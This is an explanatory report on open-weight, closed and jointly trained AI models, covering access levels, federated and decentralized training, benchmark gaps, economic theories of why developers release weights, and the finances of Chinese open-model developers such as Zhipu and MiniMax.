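# Open and closed AI models in shared training networks: incentives, integration and safety

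## Open, closed and jointly trained models

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones are large language models, which generate text and are used in chatbots and coding assistants. Training produces files of numbers called the model's weights (or parameters). The weights start out random. The developer's computers feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the predictions are good. The trained model no longer needs the training data, so anyone who has the weights and knows how the model's architecture uses them can run it.

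Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and fine-tuning means training it further to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with the developers of 14 open language-model projects, divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and reuse. Pre-training builds a "base model" from scratch on massive amounts of text and uses the most resources. Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Reuse begins once the weights are public and other people start fine-tuning, shrinking and repackaging them.

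Training a large AI model takes far more effort than copying it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 460 years to do that, so developers rent or build data centres full of chips. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At two bytes per weight, a copy takes up six terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

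Running the copy costs money because a computer must keep all those weights in fast memory while it works. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), respondents named infrastructure and computing costs as an obstacle more often than any other (27%). The user pays these costs, while each additional copy costs the developer almost nothing. Once the files are released, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

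### Four levels of access

Some developers don't release their models' files, and those who do release different amounts. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open Models* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2025) sorts language models into four types by what an outsider can access. The examples in the table are more recent than most of the paper's.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can do | Example in late 2026 |
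|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | Weights, architecture, code and training data, under a free licence | Run, change and pass on the model; study what went into it; repeat the training, given enough chips | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |
| Open-weight | Weights and architecture | Run the model on private machines and fine-tune it by any method, within the licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Ergo (Amazon) |
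| Gray-box | An API with some tuning controls | Send requests, and train small add-ons for a model that otherwise stays fixed | Models hosted by Together AI |
| Black-box | An API or app that exchanges text | Send requests and reword them | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. At the gray-box level, the provider keeps the main model frozen but lets customers train either an adapter (a small extra layer of weights attached to the model) or a "soft prompt" (a string of numbers placed before the user's words to steer the answer). Agrawal and Mayer note that gray-box models are typically open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers. The label therefore describes the customer's access more than the model itself, since a firm that downloads the same weights has an open model.

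The most important practical distinction is whether a user has the model's weights. A user who has them can retrain them all, or freeze nearly all of them and train a small addition. The second option takes surprisingly little memory. Agrawal and Mayer cite QLoRA, a 2023 method that can fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on one graphics chip with less than 48 gigabytes of memory. A user without the weights can do only what the provider's API allows, for as long as the provider allows it, and the user's data passes through the provider's machines. Amazon (2026), introducing Ergo on 1 December, said its customers want open weights for control, so that they can run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey use both open and closed models, while 29% use only open ones and 21% only closed ones.

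### What "open" releases contain

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI. As Linåker and colleagues summarise it, a system qualifies if its weights, its code, and its training data "or sufficiently detailed information of it" are all under open-source licences. Very few well-known releases meet this definition. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe, which the AI definition requires. The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this count come from the OSI's older definition for software. Mozilla itself follows common usage and calls any model with downloadable weights open.

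Licences are separate from data, and they vary more. The licence for Meta's Llama 3 requires a company whose products have over 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and Agrawal and Mayer don't count Llama as open source because of restrictions like this. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and several Kimi models as open weights with unrestricted use, so Agrawal and Mayer's description of open-weight licences in general as restrictive looks out of date, or at least too broad. Even specialists disagree about how to classify some models. Agrawal and Mayer call Mistral-7B open source because of its permissive licence, while the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put it on a timeline of open-weight models in a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*. Critics use the term "openwashing" when a developer markets a restrictively licensed model as "open source".

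Fully open models exist. The *Openness Index* from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, awards up to 18 points: six for availability (whether people can download the weights and what the licence permits) and twelve for transparency about data and methods. Olmo 3, the Swiss model Apertus and K2 Think V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models, each earn 16. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall a little short because, as Lambert points out, Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it. These models do not top the capability rankings. Only one of the fifteen most open models on the index, a Nemotron, has a score on Artificial Analysis' capability index. It scored 14, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is open-weight only, scored 46.

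### Three ways to share the work

The cases described so far involve one developer who trains a model and then decides what to give away. Separate parties can also train, improve or run models together.

In federated learning, members train a shared model on data that they cannot or will not pool, with a group of hospitals as the standard example. A server sends the current model to the members, each member trains it for a while on its own records, and each sends back only the change in the weights. The server combines the changes, usually by an average weighted towards members with more data, and sends out the improved model for another round. Agrawal and Mayer distinguish a cross-device form, in which the members are phones and the model has to be small, from a cross-silo form, in which they are organisations with data centres and the model can have billions of weights. With foundation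 models, members seldom train from scratch. They fine-tune an existing model and often exchange only adapters, which are far smaller than the model. Members need their own copy of the model to do any of this. If the model is a black box, they can train little except the prompt, and every request sends their private records to the provider. Agrawal and Mayer therefore want federated learning to use only open models.

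Decentralized training pools computing power from members who want a model that none of them could afford to train alone. Their machines are scattered across the internet, where connections are slow. Inside a data centre, chips exchange updates after every training step. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, sending a full update for a model of 10 billion weights would take about 27 minutes. So each participant trains its own copy for many steps and then sends only the net change, called a pseudo-gradient, often in compressed form. The network merges these changes into one model. Some of these networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone may join without approval, so they need a way to tell honest work from junk. A model can also have many contributors without decentralized training. BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience project, drew on more than 1,000 contributors from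 66 nations, as Linåker and colleagues recount, but its training relied on one French supercomputer.

Developers can also leave every model unchanged and combine the models' answers. Software chooses which model should handle each request, or has one model draft an answer and another check it. Closed models can easily take part because nobody has to reveal their weights. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, a coding product that passes work between Anthropic and OpenAI models, is a commercial example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Copilot Fusion came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding-agent index at half the cost per task. One company runs Copilot Fusion and buys access to the other companies' models, so it is only loosely a shared network, but the same approach would work for a group of equals. Such a group would not gain a new model, so if a member left,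 the group would lose the abilities of that member's model.

### How far open models trail

In late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are a few months behind the best closed models on broad indexes, and further behind on some kinds of work. Anyone who builds on an open model, alone or in a network, starts from that level.

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched in October to track capability over time on one continuous scale. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had been at that level for 64 days. By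 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out and the lag increases daily until one does. The lag for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open model from an American company, was 177 days. Earlier flagships came out 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025) and 95 days (Kimi K3, in July 2026), which does not look like a steady trend in either direction.

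Epoch AI averages over a longer period, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Mozilla quoted the four-month figure in September, so that average excludes the autumn's releases. Mozilla's own reading of the index on 1 September was a gap of 5 points. The gap changes with every release, so a forecast from any one reading is unreliable. *Prediction*, a company blog post by Dborin from June, extended the trend on a single index and projected a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka measured 93.

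Lag in months shows when closed models passed a given level, but the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is more useful for seeing how much better they are now. It averages tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, each weighted at a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, so a model's strength in other languages barely affects its score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October, the leading closed model scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46. The best model that anyone could download that day scored 32. In November Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top closed score to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

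The gap was 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one. Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder and, for the first time, based most of the index (60%) on questions or answers that the public cannot see. Harder tests alone could spread the scores out, but secrecy may also matter, because developers can train towards a public test, on purpose or by accident, but not towards a hidden one. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Amazon's figures for Ergo follow the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro (77.9%) and Ergo (74.2%) both beat Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%). On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon keeps out of training data, Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. Amazon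 picked those tasks and has a model to sell, but that bias should favour Ergo over Opus 5.5.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. In the October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among all open and closed models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests complex command-line tasks. On scientific research workflows, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons include only closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

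Open, closed and jointly trained models raise three questions. Who pays for training if anyone can copy the model for free? How can the owner of a closed model join a shared network without giving up the weights? And is it safe to release weights that nobody can take back?

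## Why a developer would give its weights away

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls giving the result away "unsustainable" and predicts that it "will not continue". Long works at Pluralis Research, and the paper proposes an alternative in which contributors train a model together and own shares in it, so Long has a reason to be critical of free release.

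Long accepts that a developer with lagging models can sensibly release weights to win users and get programmers' attention. Long also allows that a developer could earn its return without charging for access, as long as the people who use models eventually pay back more than the training cost. Whether free release can last therefore depends on how much a developer can earn from a model without selling access to it.

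### The price of a model that anyone can host

The developer of a closed model can keep out people who haven't paid, which economists call excludability. Publishing the weights ends this, because any company with enough chips can then download the model, run it and sell answers through its own API. That company has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of running the model.

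Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of requests costs any host $1.00 in chips and electricity, and that the developer needs to charge $1.50 to recover its training costs. A rival host can charge $1.05 to run the same batch on the same model. The developer has to match that price or lose the customer, and either way it can't recover its training costs.

In practice, hosts keep some pricing power because running a large model takes machine-learning staff, testing and monitoring as well as chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that only a small part of the market for AI services can turn published weights into a working product. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) adds that a small number of hosting companies do this work, and that most users can reach an open model only through a paid API or an expensive computing setup.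 But the developer shares this pricing power with every other competent host.

Customers don't choose models on price alone either. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes research which found that closed models cost users six times as much as open ones on average, yet accounted for about 80% of use. Many customers will evidently pay a large premium, but at present they mostly pay it to developers of closed models.

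### What a developer can earn instead

A company can give one product away and sell something that people need alongside it, which economists call a complement. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews earlier research on open-source software and finds that most of it explains this way why companies release software for free. For an AI developer, the complement could be hosting, business support, or an app that a better model improves.

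The history of software shows that this can work, though not always for the people who wrote the software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* describes how Microsoft went from open hostility towards Linux, the free operating system, to supporting it on its cloud service. Amazon Web Services built a profitable business by running open software that it did not own on its servers. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make a similar argument about AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They expect tight control over complements to concentrate the market in a few firms, and think the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that chooses openness. If they are right, free weights will come mainly from companies that already make money elsewhere.

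Outsiders can also improve an open model by fine-tuning it, finding its faults, and publishing data and methods that the developer can use in its next model. Leisten (2025), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, developed a theory in which a founder either builds a general-purpose model that a community of developers adapts to particular uses, or designs everything itself and sells access. Leisten finds that the founder sometimes earns more in the open case, despite having no access to sell, because the community does the fine-tuning. Users don't necessarily get the right mix of models, however. In the theory, open models are often too specialised, because each developer adapts the model for its own purposes, while closed ones are too general.

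Habibi offers some evidence that outsiders respond to a release. In February 2023 Meta made its first LLaMA model available to researchers. Habibi compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers and about 4,800 people who worked on unrelated software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The comparison left out Meta's employees. After the release, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

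LLaMA may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers' activity was already growing somewhat faster before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, in data ending the day before that launch. The increase in contributions to public projects, which Meta could most easily learn from, was about 37%. Among industry researchers, the change in public contributions was not statistically significant.

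Adoption has some value to a developer even if nobody sends back improvements. According to a statement quoted in *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), when other companies build on a developer's tools, the developer can more easily bring their innovations into its own products. *Open (for Business)* (2023) describes the same process more critically, arguing that large companies use open AI to set the standards for everyone else while benefiting from the free labour of outside contributors.

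Finally, a company might release a model to hurt a competitor that sells one. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls this "layer defense". A company that makes its profits in one layer of the industry, such as chips, pays for free products in a neighbouring layer so that nobody can charge much there. Customers who spend less on models can then spend more on chips. This makes sense for a company that sells a large share of those chips, because a small chipmaker would pay for the free model while its larger rivals got most of the extra sales.

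### How much of the return comes later

A developer loses sales as soon as it opens a model, while many of these benefits come later. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to measure this trade-off by treating the market as a two-stage game. First, each owner chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. Then downstream developers, who build applications or fine-tuned versions, choose which model to build on.

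Jamison and Yu describe the downstream developer's choice with an adoption equation:

appeal = *A* × quality + *β* × openness + *γ* × (quality × openness) + *α* × price + other features

Price means the cost of using the model, which for an open model is mostly computing. The *γ* term lets openness matter more or less for better models. A standard formula, the multinomial logit, then converts appeal into market shares, so a more appealing model gets more developers but not all of them.

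Another equation links today's openness to the quality of the owner's next model:

next quality = *ρ* × current quality + *θ* × number of downstream developers + effect of the next model's size + chance

Together, the equations describe a loop. Openness attracts developers, their work helps the owner build a better model, and the better model attracts more developers. An owner might therefore accept losses now to keep the loop going.

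The data come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Jamison and Yu counted how many developers built on each of 95 open models every month from July 2023 to October 2025. The models came from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They measured quality with an Artificial Analysis index that runs from 0 to 1. They scored openness themselves by averaging six marks for weights, licence, training data, architecture, fine-tuning and ease of running. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.92, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42.

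Jamison and Yu estimate *β* at 6.45 and *γ* at −14.92, so openness increases a model's share if its quality is below 0.43 and reduces it if its quality is higher. For a model of median quality (0.169), raising openness by 0.1 increases its share by about 48%, relative to the share of developers who choose none of these models. For the best model in the data (0.575), the same change reduces it by about 19%. They suggest that high-quality models need too much computing power for most people to run, so openness is worth less to them. That could explain why the benefit shrinks to zero as quality rises, but not why it turns negative.

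They find that 100 more downstream developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, or five points out of a hundred. That is a large effect, but the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models and is significant only at the 10% level.

To get from these estimates to the value of openness, Jamison and Yu assume that each owner picks the most profitable level. A profit-seeking owner would keep opening its model until the next small step cost as much as it brought in:

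immediate benefit + value today of later benefits = immediate cost

They find that the immediate benefit covers less than half of the immediate cost and conclude that owners must be counting on later gains to cover the rest. Of the four owners they examined separately, only Qwen showed a statistically clear immediate return.

In an invented example, opening a model costs its developer $100 million in lost sales and immediately brings in $45 million. To break even, the developer needs later gains worth at least $55 million today. If those gains arrive in two years and the developer discounts future money at 20% a year, they must total about $79 million (55 × 1.2 × 1.2).

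The "less than half" figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because Jamison and Yu had no direct data on what openness costs. To estimate the cost, they assumed that each additional downstream developer is worth 2.5 units of profit to the owner, ignored later benefits, and chose the cost that best explained the openness they observed. They then held that cost fixed and estimated the immediate and later benefits. This second step valued an additional developer at 0.03 units, about one-eightieth of what the first step had assumed.

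Repeating the two steps until they agreed might have solved the problem, but Jamison and Yu report that the calculation is unstable. When they also tried starting values of 1 and 5, the estimated cost parameter was 0.0016 in one case and 211 in the other, but later benefits still made up most of the return in both. The results therefore support the direction of the finding more than its size.

Even the direction depends on the assumption that owners maximise profit. If a company opened a model out of conviction, for prestige or to please its government, this method could count that motive as expected future profit. The period is also short. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they had too little data to estimate the long-run value precisely and that they left out competition with closed models.

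Two further limits matter for Long's claim. Every model in the data already has public weights and gets full marks for them, so the differences in openness come from licences, documentation and ease of use. The study therefore provides little direct evidence on whether to publish weights or keep them private. The calculation also leaves out training costs, because the owner of a finished model has already spent that money, however open the model becomes. Opening a model could therefore be the right choice even if training it wasn't worth the money.

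### Which developers can afford to build open models

Habibi's theory does include the decision to build. It starts with a company that owns some share of the applications that could use a language model. If the company keeps its model closed, it can sell access to everyone else, but only its own work improves the model. If it opens the model, it gives up those sales, but outside users' work also improves the model, which raises the profits of the company's own applications. Because opening is permanent and a closed model can still be opened later, the company has a reason to wait.

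The theory predicts that a company opens its model when the model is only slightly better than the best open alternative. With a larger lead, customers will pay more for access, so the company keeps the model closed. Habibi's data on 86 models fit this prediction. A model that beat the best open one by 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge scored out of 100, was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. This is a correlation, but it matches Long's view that free release suits developers that are behind.

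The incentive to open a model also depends on the company's size, and is strongest between the extremes. A small company has few applications of its own to improve and needs the money from selling access. A company that owns nearly all the applications gains little from outsiders because it already does most of the work. For companies between these extremes, outside help is worth more than the lost sales. In the data, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to open a given model than other for-profit developers, after adjusting for the model's quality. With only three companies, this difference could reflect their particular strategies as much as their size.

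Habibi assumes that a new model costs more to develop as the best open model improves. Small and large companies can both profit from building one at first, but only companies with many applications can do so once good open models exist. Long's prediction therefore looks plausible for an independent developer with nothing else to sell, and much less plausible for a large company that uses its own models. However, the theory has only one company making these choices, and Habibi chose the numbers to show general patterns and did not estimate them from company accounts.

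In the theory, companies also have a reason to influence how productive the open-source community is. A company with a small lead gains from investing in the community because it expects to use the community's work. A company with a large lead gains from making the community less productive, for instance by lobbying for regulation. A closed leader also charges less for access than would maximise its current revenue, because customers who leave will use the open rival and help improve it.

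### When openness also helps a competitor

So far, the developer has had to choose between selling access and opening the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies a developer that can do both, selling access to its model as a service and deciding how open to make it. Openness here covers the weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, so a developer can be partly open.

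In the first of two periods, an established developer sells access to its model to a deployer, a company that adapts the model for its own users. The developer sets either a high or a low fee. In the second period, a new developer offers a rival model at the low fee, and the deployer can stay or switch.

Openness makes the first model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer does more with it. But openness also makes the rival cheaper to adapt, since the deployer can reuse published tools and technical details. The deployer's experience pulls the other way. The more it has worked with the first model, the less it costs to keep adapting that model, and in the basic version of the theory none of this experience carries over to the rival. When both models cost the same in the second period, the deployer stays if

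*k* × first-period adaptation ≥ first-period openness

where *k* measures how much the deployer learns from experience. The developer has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to the values that they use in several of their charts, with fees of 2.5 and 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| Strategy | Learning (*k*) in this example | First-period fee | Openness | First-period adaptation | Deployer's choice in period two |
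|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost too much. In this case, called Harvest, the developer opens its model fully to encourage use, charges the high fee while it can, and then lets the deployer leave.

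With somewhat stronger learning, the deployer becomes worth keeping as a customer. In this case, called Defend, the developer still charges the high fee but cuts openness sharply so that the rival gets less help. As learning grows stronger still, experience does more to keep the deployer from leaving, and the developer can gradually open up again.

Once learning is strong enough, the developer earns more by charging the low fee. In this case, called Dominate, the deployer uses the model heavily and gains so much experience with it that it stays with the developer even though the model is almost fully open. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning strengthens, and a developer with a nearly open model may expect either to lose its customers or to keep them.

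### What mandates and subsidies would do

Xu and colleagues then ask what happens if a government requires full openness. A developer using Harvest is already fully open, so nothing changes. A developer using Defend has to become fully open while charging the same fee, which makes adaptation cheaper and raises total welfare. Total welfare here is the profits of both developers and the deployer plus the benefit to users.

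Under Dominate, the rule can backfire. The developer was charging a low fee to keep the deployer, but full openness now makes the rival too attractive for that to work. With no future sales to protect, the developer switches to the high fee. In the example with *k* at 0.26, openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.50, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. First-period adaptation drops from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period adaptation rises from 13.6 to 14.1 because the rival is now cheaper to adapt. Total welfare falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

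The trap can occur in the theory, but in this example it appears only when *k* lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the theory allows with these numbers. At any lower value, the mandate leaves welfare unchanged or increases it. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the rival model, or if the published material helps the rival less. The trap is a reason for governments to watch how developers change their prices after a disclosure rule, but a poor general argument against such rules.

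A government subsidy that pays part of the deployer's fee for each unit of use can also move the developer from Defend to Harvest, for some values of *k*. The model then becomes fully open, and both developers, the deployer and users gain, before counting the cost to the government.

For other values, the subsidy moves the developer from Dominate to Defend. In the paper's example, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5, so the switch raises the deployer's payment per unit from 0.8 to 2.0, net of the subsidy. The developer also makes the model less open. The deployer does less adaptation in both periods, and welfare falls even before counting the public money. With those numbers, the harmful switch happens only when *k* is between about 0.180 and 0.187. Where the subsidy leaves the strategy unchanged, the deployer pays less.

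A merger between the developer and deployer removes their conflict over openness. If the merged company uses only its own model, it charges itself no fee and can't lose the customer to a rival, so it chooses full openness. This fits Habibi's finding that companies with their own applications have more reason to open their models. But the merged company may miss out on a rival model that would have been cheaper to adapt, so a merger can leave users worse off when learning is weak.

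All of these results depend on the developer being able to charge a fee for a fully open model. Xu and colleagues have in mind a developer that releases weights and also sells a hosted version, as Alibaba does with Qwen. In an appendix, they explain that they leave out deployers that run the weights themselves and rival companies that host the same model, but this competition makes open models hard to charge for.

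Adding rival hosts would change the conclusions. A developer using Harvest could no longer combine full openness with a high fee, because the deployer could buy the same model elsewhere for about the cost of running it. The developer might do better to share documentation and tools while keeping the weights private. A full-openness mandate would no longer lead to the price rise behind the openness trap, since competition would hold the fee down. But the developer would lose income that could have paid for its next model. Because the theory takes model quality as given, it can't show whether the developer would still build that model.

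## Who has paid for open models so far

Selling access to their models is now the main business of several companies that publish weights, even though competition from other hosts should make an open model hard to charge for. Two of them, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and have to publish accounts. Their customers pay for running the models and for a small part of the research, while investors pay for the rest. Other open models have come from chip makers, cloud companies, governments and charities, which don't need the model itself to make a profit.

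### Start-ups that sell access to their own models

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models, and anyone can download the weights of GLM-5. The company's legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* gives revenue of 724 million yuan and a loss of 4.7 billion yuan. Research and development cost 3.2 billion yuan, more than four times revenue.

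Almost three-quarters of that revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. A free download doesn't come with staff and support, so Zhipu could charge a good price for them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 49% on installations and 19% on models it ran for customers in the cloud.

Zhipu's business then changed within six months. Li reports in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* that revenue in the first half of 2026 rose fivefold from a year earlier to 954 million yuan, with 86.5% coming from the API and related cloud services. The gross margin on those services rose from just below zero to 24.6%, but Zhipu had also roughly doubled its average API price since the start of the year.

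A shortage of computing power may explain how Zhipu could double its prices even though rivals can host the same model. According to Zhipu's annual results, demand for computing power has exceeded the industry's supply since February 2026. When every host is short of chips, none of them can take many customers by undercutting the others. If that explains the price rise, Zhipu's margin could shrink once chips are easier to get. Zhipu also sells a subscription for programmers, which had more than 242,000 paying users, some of whom may be paying for convenience. The accounts don't show how much revenue came from open models and how much from any models that Zhipu keeps private.

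MiniMax started with a different business, its own apps. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows revenue of $79 million and a loss before tax of $1.87 billion. Most of that loss came from accounting rules rather than spending. Jiemian's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO* explains that the company's value rose before it listed, and the rules count the higher value of investors' preferred shares as a loss. Without such items, MiniMax lost $250 million. Its apps brought in two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, but in the first half of 2026, 63% came from selling model access and other services to developers and businesses, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

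The adjusted losses in the table leave out share revaluations and staff pay in the form of shares.

| | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, first half 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 724m yuan | 954m yuan | $79m | $117m |
| Largest source | Installations (74%) | API (86.5%) | Own apps (67%) | Model access and business services (63%) |
| Gross margin | 41% | 26% | 25% | 18% |
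| Adjusted loss | 3,182m yuan | 1,964m yuan | $250m | $293m |
| Adjusted loss per 1 of revenue | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Zhipu and MiniMax lose less per unit of revenue than they did in 2025, but their adjusted losses were larger in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Gross profit covered about 12% of research spending at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculates that Zhipu's half-year gross profit grew by about 160 million yuan while its research spending grew by about 540 million.

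More recent revenue figures are much higher. Zhipu's managers told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. According to Huxiu, this is twelve times August's revenue of about 900 million yuan, which was nearly as much as revenue for the whole first half of the year. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's annualised revenue for August at $800 million.

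At the API margin of 24.6%, Zhipu's August revenue would leave about 220 million yuan of gross profit. That would cover 62% of its monthly research spending, which averaged about 355 million yuan in the first half of the year. The same calculation for MiniMax gives 24%. These rough estimates assume that August was a typical month and that research spending stays flat, which it hasn't done at either company.

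For now, shareholders cover the losses of Zhipu and MiniMax. Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion (around $4 billion) by selling new shares in July, more than ten times its adjusted loss for the first half. MiniMax held $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the first-half rate. This funding depends on investor sentiment. Zhipu's share price rose from HK$116 at its January listing to a peak of HK$2,980 in June, then fell 60% by the end of August.

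Moonshot had not yet gone public, so it published no accounts, but press reports describe a similar business. ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at $200 million in April and $300 million in June. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* that more than 70% of revenue comes from the API. In July, after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The round raised almost twelve times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June.

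Chinese developers also reduce one another's costs. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, cites two estimates that about 80% of the computing behind a leading model goes to research and experiments, and 20% to training the final version. Detailed technical reports from one company let the others avoid repeating experiments that failed. If a model would cost $100 million in computing, and other companies' reports made half of the experiments unnecessary, the cost would fall to $60 million. Developers of closed models can read the same reports, but Lambert expects them to gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

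### A head start before the weights come out

A developer can sell a new model for a while before publishing the weights, and during that time it has no rival hosts. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 around 17 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. It also sold Kimi K3.1 Pro for about two weeks before releasing the weights on 4 November.

The first of these head starts was worth less than it could have been because Moonshot ran short of computing power. TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* reports that Kimi stopped accepting new users on the evening of 19 July, two days after the launch. For most of the ten days, Moonshot was the only seller and couldn't serve everyone who wanted to buy.

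At June's rate of $300 million a year, ten days of sales bring in about $8 million. Sales were probably higher after the launch, but even ten times that rate would bring in only $82 million, before the cost of running the model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, so a ten-day head start can't pay for one. It could still win customers who stay on Moonshot's API after other hosts appear, since switching takes some work.

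Moonshot is also looking for income that continues after release. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them host Kimi in return for a share of the revenue. Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* describes revenue-sharing licences as an experiment by several open developers, and says a lot depends on whether it works. Such a deal would suit a developer that is short of chips, because the cloud companies would supply the machines. It would also make the model less open, because hosts could no longer sell it without paying.

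### Where the savings and profits go

Much of the benefit of an open model goes to companies that had no part in training it. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, is one example. In *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, Constantin (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June. The direct cost of serving customers rose from about $50 to about $150 for every $100 they paid.

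Harvey was renting closed models when its customers adopted a new version of its AI agents, and its use of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill) rose twentyfold. In August it released its own model, made by further training Kimi K3. Its gross margin then became positive again.

The new model may not be the only reason Harvey's margin rose, because Harvey changed other things about its use of AI at the same time. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also didn't say how far above zero the margin rose. Harvey still pays for closed models. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so.

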